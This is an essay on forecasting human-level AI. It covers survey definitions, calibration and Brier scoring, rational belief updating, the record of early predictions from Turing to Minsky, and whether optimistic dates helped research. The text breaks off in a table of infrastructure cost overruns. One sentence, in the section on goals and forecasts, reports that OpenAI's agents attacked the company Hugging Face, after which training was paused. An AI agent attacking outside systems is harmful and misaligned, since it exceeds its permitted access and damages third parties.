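# Can a Date for Human-Level AI Be Defended? Timeline Forecasts and Their Record

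## What it means to give a date for human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across cognitive work, from bookkeeping to scientific research. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym with no agreed definition. Researchers have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s, and company leaders and professional forecasters now do the same. These forecasts, known as timelines, matter because they suggest how long lawmakers, workers and safety researchers have to prepare.

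Forecasts of human-level AI usually give a round number of years, such as 20 or 50. An engineer who says a bridge will take four years can list the remaining jobs and point to how long they took on other bridges. Someone who says human-level AI is 20 years away would need to describe what counts as human-level AI, estimate how much progress is still needed, and give a reason to expect the pace to hold.

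AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tried to measure distance and speed directly in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield, and what fraction of the way to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time. An answer of "ten years, and a fifth of the way" implies 40 more years at constant speed. The method comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who found that it gave much later dates than asking people outright. But the fraction is a guess, and constant speed is doubtful. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues put a similar question about speed to researchers in 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), most said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

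A forecaster who can't reliably estimate how much progress human-level AI still requires can still defend a date by showing that earlier forecasts of the same kind came true about as often as they should have. Whether anyone can check that record depends on what forecasters mean by "20 years".

### Dates, rolling horizons and distributions

A forecast with a single date, such as "by 2045", is easy to check, because it is wrong if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then. But it doesn't show how surprised the forecaster would be if human-level AI arrived in 2035 or 2070.

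A rolling horizon is a forecast that stays the same number of years away as time passes. Someone who says "20 years" in 1990, and again in 2000 and 2010, has moved the predicted date from 2010 to 2030, and no passing year can refute the claim. This is sometimes evasion, but a consistent belief can produce the same behaviour, as the last part of this section explains.

A probability distribution assigns a chance to every year. Forecasters usually summarise it by its median, the year by which they give a 50% chance that the event has happened. The median alone leaves out how likely they think much earlier or later dates are. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but also a 10% chance that they would do so by 2027.

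Confusing one summary of a forecast with another can also make a change look bigger than it was. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed his date back. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) says that some of the articles had compared the forecasters' old modal year (the single most likely one) with newer medians. The mode of such a forecast tends to fall before the median, because AI can't arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late. Comparing medians with medians shows a real delay, but a smaller one than the headlines suggested. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland from 2031 to the start of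 2035.

Most people don't have a full probability distribution in mind, so surveyors have to build one. Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent (a year and a probability for each), fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The wording of the question matters even more. Half the respondents in 2023 named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years ahead for the first group and 34 for the second. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

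### What counts as arrival

AI Impacts' surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is the qualification, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts chose this strict wording partly because it feared people had taken earlier versions to mean a fairly low level of performance. The surveys also ask about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and again tell respondents to think of feasibility.

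Other groups define human-level AI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that kept the initials HLMI but used them for "human-level machine intelligence", which has a lower standard. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer definition. It was published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares machines with an educated adult on ten components of cognition, such as processing speed, and leaves out economics.

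| Target | Work covered | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human cost |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Below human cost |
| Human-level machine intelligence (2019 survey) | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid for the task in 2019 | None stated |
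| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times human cost |
| AGI (*A Definition of AGI*) | Ten cognitive components, equally weighted | A well-educated adult | None stated |

A system that could do all the world's desk work but couldn't wire a house might meet the institute's definition of AGI, but it would not qualify as HLMI. The institute also allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and a price well above a human wage, although it uses a better worker as the benchmark and requires the system to be on sale. On balance, its AGI would be expected to come before HLMI. Yet the panel's experts gave a median of 2050, against 2042 for HLMI in the latest AI Impacts round, which researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek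 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, summarises that round. The choice of respondents and the wording of the question can evidently affect the date more than the definition does.

The panel's median date of 2050 is also conditional. It assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and experts gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying 80% by the 50% implied by a median gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, lower than a reader would infer from an ordinary median date. The 40% is only approximate because medians across a panel need not multiply neatly.

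Respondents gave oddly different dates for the two AI Impacts targets, HLMI and full automation of labour. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 survey put HLMI in 2047 and full automation in 2116, about 70 years later. In 2016, respondents who had to name a year put HLMI 40 years away and full automation 90, and in the latest round the gap is still 56 years.

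Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers. They assigned the questions to random subsets of their sample, so a difference in who answered is an unlikely cause. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through examples may have made automation seem harder. Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

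That last misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, but the survey's wording rules out that requirement. The report still usefully distinguishes between a capability existing in one laboratory, firms using it widely, and its transforming society. The second stage may come years after the first, and the third later still, so a forecast for one can't be used as a forecast for the others.

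If wording explains the gap, the same researchers with the same beliefs can give 2047 or 2116 depending on the question, and neither year better represents what experts think. The result also depends on how the answers are combined. For full automation in the 2016 survey, the 90 years above is the median answer, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a paper on the same survey, gives 122 years by averaging the individual forecasts.

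### Scoring a forecaster

Someone has to rule on whether an event happened before a forecast of it can be scored. Forecasters call this ruling the resolution and try to fix its criteria in advance. Such criteria are hard to set for human-level AI, and people already dispute whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute lets its panel decide by majority vote. This avoids having to test a machine in every occupation, but forecasters must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. It is also easy to confuse the share of votes with the probability of a majority. Someone who is sure that 60% of panelists will say yes is nearly certain of a majority, so their probability should be close to 100%, not 60%. A reader commented under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, that the institute revised its report after critics found this kind of error in its treatment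 of another question.

Once forecasts resolve, we can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happened. About 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome across all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on five invented questions.

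| Question | Cautious | Bold | Happened? | Cautious, squared gap | Bold, squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 70% | 99% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 60% | 99% | No | 0.36 | 0.9801 |
| 4 | 30% | 1% | No | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | No | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.112** | **0.196** |

Both forecasters leaned the right way on four of the five questions. The bold forecaster scored better on those four but worse overall, because of a confident mistake on the fifth.

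Five questions are too few to judge calibration well, however. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten separate events a 70% chance each, the most likely number of hits is seven, but it will be anywhere from five to nine about 92% of the time. About a hundred such forecasts are needed to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true only 55% of the time.

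Human-level AI will arrive only once, if at all, so if a forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and it arrives in 2034, that alone can't show whether the forecast was poor or this was the one time in ten that the forecaster allowed for. A median date gives a 50% probability of arrival by that year, so the squared gap between the probability and the outcome is 0.25 whether or not human-level AI arrives by then, and the score can't separate good forecasts from bad ones.

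So the record has to come from nearer milestones. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, but some will resolve soon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left, the panel's numbers looked low. Skill at forecasting software tasks a few months ahead may not carry over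 to all cognitive work decades ahead, but people can check it in time to use the answer.

### When a forecast may move

There is one test that doesn't have to wait for the outcome. A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year, on average, ought to be more confident today. Take a fixed claim, such as "human-level AI by 2045", and write *p*ₜ for the probability that someone gives it in year *t*. If the person updates rationally, then

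E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything known in year *t*] = *p*ₜ.

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. A forecaster should not be able to predict which way their probability for a fixed date will drift.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a usable statistic from this. It is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. If the question eventually resolves, the expected sum for a rational forecaster is *p*₀(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting probability. For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. Augenblick and Rabin applied the measure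 to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have.

The condition constrains the average change in a forecast, which can differ from the most common change. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, and a constant rate of 3.4% puts the median arrival date 20 years away. If a year passes without human-level AI, the probability that it arrives by the original date falls from 50% to 48.2%. The forecaster could have predicted that fall with 97% confidence and still have met the condition, because the small chance of a jump to 100% balances it exactly: 0.034 × 100% + 0.966 × 48.2% comes to 50%.

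The same forecaster's median is still 20 years away. If ten years pass without human-level AI, it will again be 20 years away, and the chance of arrival by the original date will have fallen to 29%. This is the honest form of the rolling horizon, and it requires the forecaster to accept a 16% chance of arrival within five years and a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 40. Someone who would have dismissed the idea of arrival within five years never held this belief, and can't use it to defend their forecast once the 20 years have passed.

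A median date can also move later because doubt grows about whether the search is on the right track. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. At first, the searcher has an even chance of finding it by the fifth drawer. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has dropped to 67%, and the even-chance point has moved to the seventh drawer. After seven, the chance is 33%, and there is no even-chance point because the letter is probably somewhere else. Meanwhile, the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17% to 33%. A forecaster who suspects that present methods may never reach human level can likewise grow more doubtful that they ever will, while giving the coming year better odds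 than they gave the year before.

The test is hard to apply to real AI forecasts because most give only a date. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of expected values alone can't establish that a forecaster's revisions were unreasonable, since any path might be reasonable if we don't know how wide the uncertainty was. The AI Futures Project's record of its authors' medians illustrates the problem. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by January 2026. Kokotajlo's fell to 2027 by the end of 2022, stayed there for two years and then moved later. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines again. Anyone who bet in early 2025 that the earlier trend would continue would have lost. But these figures are only medians, and the authors reconstructed some of the early ones afterwards. A fair test would need the same people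 to give a probability each year for the same event by the same date.

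## Dated predictions since 1950 and what their failure shows

Most of the famous early predictions about thinking machines date from 1950 to 1970, and their deadlines have passed. They are the longest available record of how forecasts in this field turn out, but several of the quotations mean less in context than they seem to, and one may be invented.

### Turing's fifty years

The mathematician Alan Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one people could test. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

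Turing's dated prediction was less demanding. He believed that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore need to fool the interrogator in only three games out of ten. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI models that imitate particular people, notes that the 70% figure was never part of the test itself.

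No machine had succeeded by 2000. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) mention many attempts over 75 years but no success before their own. They recruited 284 people, a mix of students and paid online workers. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that persona, they chose it in 36%, which is below chance but above Turing's 30%.

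But these interrogators were fairly easy to fool. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that people could spot a weak machine. It won 23% of its games overall and 27% of those with the online workers. If a program that old can come within three points of Turing's mark, the mark was low, and it is hard to say when a machine could first have met it. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier, simpler version with one partner at a time, in which people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real humans 67%.

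More time makes the game harder for the machine. When Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant misidentified the model. That is a good reason to doubt that the model passed Turing's test, but it doesn't count against his prediction, which allowed only five minutes. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for the model. The judges' final answers were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

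On the plainest reading, then, Turing was about 25 years too early. He wasn't predicting human-level AI, though, and a win in the game is poor evidence of it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Turing also predicted that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Scoring that prediction would require deciding whose speech to count.

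### Ten years for chess, twenty for everything

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that a computer would prove an important new theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics found beautiful. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". Herbert Simon had delivered the text as a speech in November 1957, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length.

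IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *The Mechanization of Mathematics* dates the theorem to December 1996, when a computer proof made the front page of the *New York Times*. Simon and Newell had allowed ten years for each, but the two achievements took 40 and 39 years. The predictions about music and psychology have no clear date of success or failure, because the speech didn't say which critics or theories would count. A review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, gives such imprecision as one reason we learn so little from old long-range forecasts. Another is that forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

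Simon and Newell had little evidence to go on. They admitted in the speech that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few", and their examples included one that told the letter O from the letter A and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". A contemporary quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read about the chess program behind the prediction and remembers laughing, "because I knew too much about chess". This account is from memory and gives the wrong year for the speech, but it is plausible that someone who knew chess could judge how far there was to go better than the people who had written the program.

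Chess mattered to these researchers because many of them thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding intelligence in general. But even a forecaster in 1957 who correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1997 would have been badly wrong to expect human-level AI soon afterwards.

Simon's most quoted prediction was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, the year of Simon's essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Simon added that people would keep their comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

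Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. That seems too generous, because comparative advantage is about which tasks someone is *relatively* best at. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that a person who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work may still do best to leave the colleague the secretarial work. In the same way, machines that could do any work might leave some of it to people. The context does show that Simon was claiming machines would be technically capable of any work, not that they would do it more cheaply, so his standard was lower than the one for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys. Machines still didn't meet it by 1980. Langlois thinks the essay's other predictions, about how people and machines would divide up work, "hold up remarkably well", so evidently a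 person can be good at one kind of forecast and bad at another in the same essay.

### Good's moving date and Minsky's disputed one

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made several forecasts, and his predicted date changed over time. Muehlhauser collected the forecasts.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
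| 1962 | A machine able to design better machines, and explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than anyone at all intellectual work | More probable than not before the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

Good was unusual in giving ranges, but they failed too. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his central date moved 16 years later. His 1959 guess applied only if people built such a machine within 100 years. Good thought they probably would, and that prediction can't be proved wrong before 2059.

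Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of his contemporaries. By 1967 he was more confident, and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline passed in the 1990s and the prediction was wrong.

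The most extreme date attributed to Minsky probably shouldn't count. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. According to histories cited by Muehlhauser, Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. Decades later he told an interviewer that it was "made up". The article is unreliable in other ways. Darrach calls Turing "Ronald", misspells the name of the robot he was writing about, and imagines it exploring the moon for months at a time, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

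Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest endorsement by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981, so it doesn't settle what Minsky believed in 1970. Without the *Life* quotation, Minsky's record is one hedged prediction that failed only if "our lifetime" meant his own (he died in 2016), and one confident prediction that failed outright.

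### When the sceptics were wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 paper that compared it to alchemy. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reviewed his predictions and called them "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus had said that the optimism of the day would fade, as earlier bursts of it had, and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. He was much closer on chess than Simon, who had predicted a computer chess champion by 1967.

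Armstrong and colleagues contrast him with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers proposed that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and had a sensible plan broken into parts. Armstrong and colleagues think that, by any test available in 1955, a reader should have trusted the organisers over an outsider with no background in computing, but that this trust would have been misplaced.

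But one of Dreyfus's claims, that computers couldn't deal with the ambiguity of human language, still looked right in 2014 and is hard to maintain now. After five-minute chats, people have taken GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they chose the actual human. A defender of Dreyfus could say that the model doesn't really understand the conversation, but that is a different claim from one about what computers can do.

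The verdict changed because someone who says machines can't do a thing is right every year until a machine does it. The record therefore favours sceptics over optimists most strongly just before the sceptics are proved wrong.

### Ninety-five dates in one spreadsheet

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the wildest ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

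The 95 predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, the stated year if it gave a year with a 50% chance, and the median expert's date if it reported the views of several experts. Some people had predicted something a little below human level and others something far above it, but he left their dates unchanged because the two groups were about the same size. Phrases like "within thirty years" needed a judgement call, because they could mean a range or an end date.

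The predicted dates vary widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions are common, and seven of the dates fall after 2100. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions cluster around two decades, putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. By 2012, 15 predictions had already failed, most of them made before the funding cuts and disillusion of the 1980s and 1990s. Their graph looks much like the graph for the rest, but 15 predictions are too few to support much of a comparison.

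Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a half-serious claim that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the law. The test is fair to the law as they state it, but it doesn't address the looser idea that people pick dates they hope to live to see. A 30-year-old who predicts AI for when they are 50 would fit that idea but count against the law.

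### The mistaken column

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts did no better than non-experts attracted the most attention. They compared 62 experts with 33 non-experts, found that the graphs of their predictions were almost identical, and concluded that AI experts added no value to the question.

AI Impacts later noticed that the published spreadsheet doesn't record who was an expert. It has a column for how each person reached the prediction, with options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 entries are marked "expert authority". Someone had apparently taken that label to mean that the person was an expert, but it meant that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could be counted as an expert. Darrach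 was counted as an expert this way, because of his *Life* article or something like it. Five people, including Good, appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was a mistake.

Armstrong and colleagues had already carried the error into their 2014 follow-up paper, where they again report that expert predictions don't differ from those of non-experts and give standard deviations of 26 and 27 years for the two groups. Those figures are not reliable evidence about expertise.

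Armstrong then redid the graph with people sorted by what they do, using an edited version of the data.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the groups look quite different, though Armstrong warns that the data are "incredibly sparse". People who work on AGI are the most optimistic, as one would expect if optimists choose to work on it. The correction removes a reason for thinking that experts know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

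Predictions still cluster in the new analysis, but less tightly. In the original analysis, 36% fell in a ten-year window, while in the new one the same share falls in a fifteen-year window. The share is lower among AI researchers outside the AGI group, at 27%, but Armstrong still sees a clear tendency towards those years in every group except "everyone else".

### Why two decades?

Armstrong and Sotala repeat a common explanation for why forecasters choose dates about 20 years away. Such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecaster wrong before retirement. This may hold for someone in late middle age, but it fits Minsky badly. He was 33 in 1961, so a 20-year forecast could have been checked when he was 53.

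There are also more ordinary explanations. If forecasts are coded by their midpoints, "10 to 30 years" is recorded as 20 years, and so is "within 40 years" if the coder reads it as a range from 0 to 40. Many of the forecasters also knew one another's work. In the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the interviewer Alexander Kruel approached in 2011 and 2012. If members of a group copy each other, 30 predictions of 20 years may amount to only a few independent opinions.

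The bulge could also come from forecasters who honestly believed that human-level AI had the same small chance of arriving in any given year, since their expected date would move back with each year that passed without it. Few of them gave the probabilities that would show whether they believed this.

Muehlhauser's history also doesn't quite fit the joke that AI has "always" been 20 years away. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had embarrassed them. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. In the 1990s, futurists began talking again about human-level AI within decades. The predicted date did keep moving later, but mostly because new people repeated the old forecast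 of 20 years. Good is the clearest case of one person pushing back his own date.

### "They were always wrong, so they are wrong now"

Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions anyone can prove wrong are those that set the date too early. A prediction of 2060 may turn out to be far too late, but nobody can tell yet. This weakens the argument of sceptics, who often cite the record of failed predictions to dismiss present forecasts.

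If 80 forecasters each named a different year from 2001 to 2080 and human-level AI arrived in 2040, 39 forecasts would be too early, 40 too late and one exactly right, so the group would be almost unbiased. Yet someone who scored them at the end of 2025 would find 25 failures, all too early, and no successes, because the late forecasts could not be identified until 2040. We should therefore expect every failure recorded before human-level AI arrives to be a premature prediction, whether or not forecasters are biased.

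The failures also don't show how far away human-level AI is. In 1996 Simon's chess prediction was 29 years overdue. A sceptic who expected the future to resemble the past would have wrongly bet against a computer becoming champion in 1997.

This defence doesn't work for the pioneers, though. The dates that Simon, Minsky and Good gave have all passed, so none of their predictions could still come true and offset the failures. As a group they were too optimistic. Their colleagues may not have been, since a researcher who thought AI was a century off had little reason to publish a date and would not have been quoted much for doing so. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser cites, 42% of the computer scientists correctly expected human-level systems to take more than 50 years.

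The archive also supports one criticism that doesn't depend on waiting for the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues found that the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, even without those beyond 2100. For any set of guesses at a single true date *T*,

average squared error = variance of the guesses + (average guess − *T*)².

The last term can't be negative, so whenever human-level AI arrives, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across these predictions will be at least 26 years. It will be that small only if the average guess is exactly right. This figure includes the pending predictions as well as the failed ones, so the selection problem doesn't affect it. Some of the spread comes from people writing decades apart, and forecasters at any one time may agree more closely. But anyone who had picked a prediction from this archive and trusted it to within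 five years would have been badly overconfident.

Slow feedback is a reason to expect such errors to persist. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research which found that experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and badly when they don't. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may have to wait that long to learn whether the prediction was right, and may have stopped forecasting by then. Forecasters today can get feedback sooner by breaking the problem into parts and testing predictions about the nearer ones. Those who only report a feeling have no such early check on their judgment, which was also Simon's position in 1957.

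An unsupported claim that human-level AI is 20 years away deserves very little weight. People made that claim in 1960, when it was false, and again around 2010, when nobody could yet tell whether it was true. If forecasters give much the same number whether or not human-level AI is near, then neither a new forecast of 20 years nor the failure of earlier ones is evidence of how near it is.

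## Whether optimism about dates has helped or harmed research

A wrong date for human-level AI can still do some good if people start useful work because they believe it. It can also do harm if funders pay for something that never arrives and then refuse to fund anything similar. How much blame someone deserves for giving a wrong date depends partly on whether they meant it as a forecast, a goal or a promise.

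### Forecasts, goals and promises

The only good defence of a forecast is evidence that it is likely to be accurate. A laboratory can sensibly set a goal that it has only a one-in-five chance of reaching on time, as long as the result would be valuable enough or the attempt would produce something else worth having. A promise to a funder needs a stronger defence than a goal, because someone else bears the cost of failure. The researchers should either expect to keep it or tell the funder the real odds.

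People easily mistake a goal for a forecast. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave dates for an automated "research intern" (September 2026) and a full automated AI researcher (March 2028). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* describes these as targets, while The Information called them a "very specific prediction". Altman called them internal goals and said that OpenAI might completely fail to meet them. It is reasonable to set a goal and say this about it, but a forecaster who expects a date to be missed should give a later one.

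On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first target met, "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much help people may give it. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention, and OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary. This vagueness would matter for a forecast, because OpenAI set the date, wrote the definition and did the measuring, but it doesn't matter much for a goal, since OpenAI only has to decide whether it is satisfied with what it built.

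A company that treats a date as a goal can also slow down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such a pause might have been harder for a company that had promised investors a system by September.

### The case for being too optimistic

In 1950, Turing defended his fifty-year prediction by saying that conjectures "suggest useful lines of research" and could do no harm as long as people kept them separate from proven facts. His paper contains an example. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years to fill the 10⁹ binary digits of storage that his prediction allowed, even if they never threw anything away. He concluded that a faster method was desirable, and proposed building a simple machine, comparable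 to a child's mind, and teaching it.

Machine learning was an excellent line of research, since most AI is now based on it. But Turing reached it by calculating how long it would take to program a thinking machine by hand. Someone who merely felt that such machines were fifty years away would have had no reason to look for a faster way to program them.

The economist Albert Hirschman made a bolder argument in the 1960s, after studying development projects financed by the World Bank. He argued that people underestimate their ability to solve problems, so it is just as well that they also underestimate the problems. They start a project because it looks easy, run into trouble when it's too late to back out, and then find solutions they didn't know they could find. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand, because it hides difficulties that would have frightened people off. Applied to AI, the argument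 would be that Simon and Minsky helped to found a valuable field because they didn't realise how long the work would take.

Hirschman's best-known example is a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85% of the bamboo that supplied it flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo elsewhere and looked for faster-growing species, and the mill survived. Hirschman thought nobody would have built it if they had known the bamboo would die.

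In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested whether projects usually turn out this way. He and his colleagues spent 20 years collecting figures on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. They compared actual construction costs with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. They also compared actual use in the first year or so, such as passengers carried or power generated, with the forecasts. If Hirschman was right, benefits should typically have exceeded their forecasts by more than costs exceeded their estimates.

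| Project type | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |
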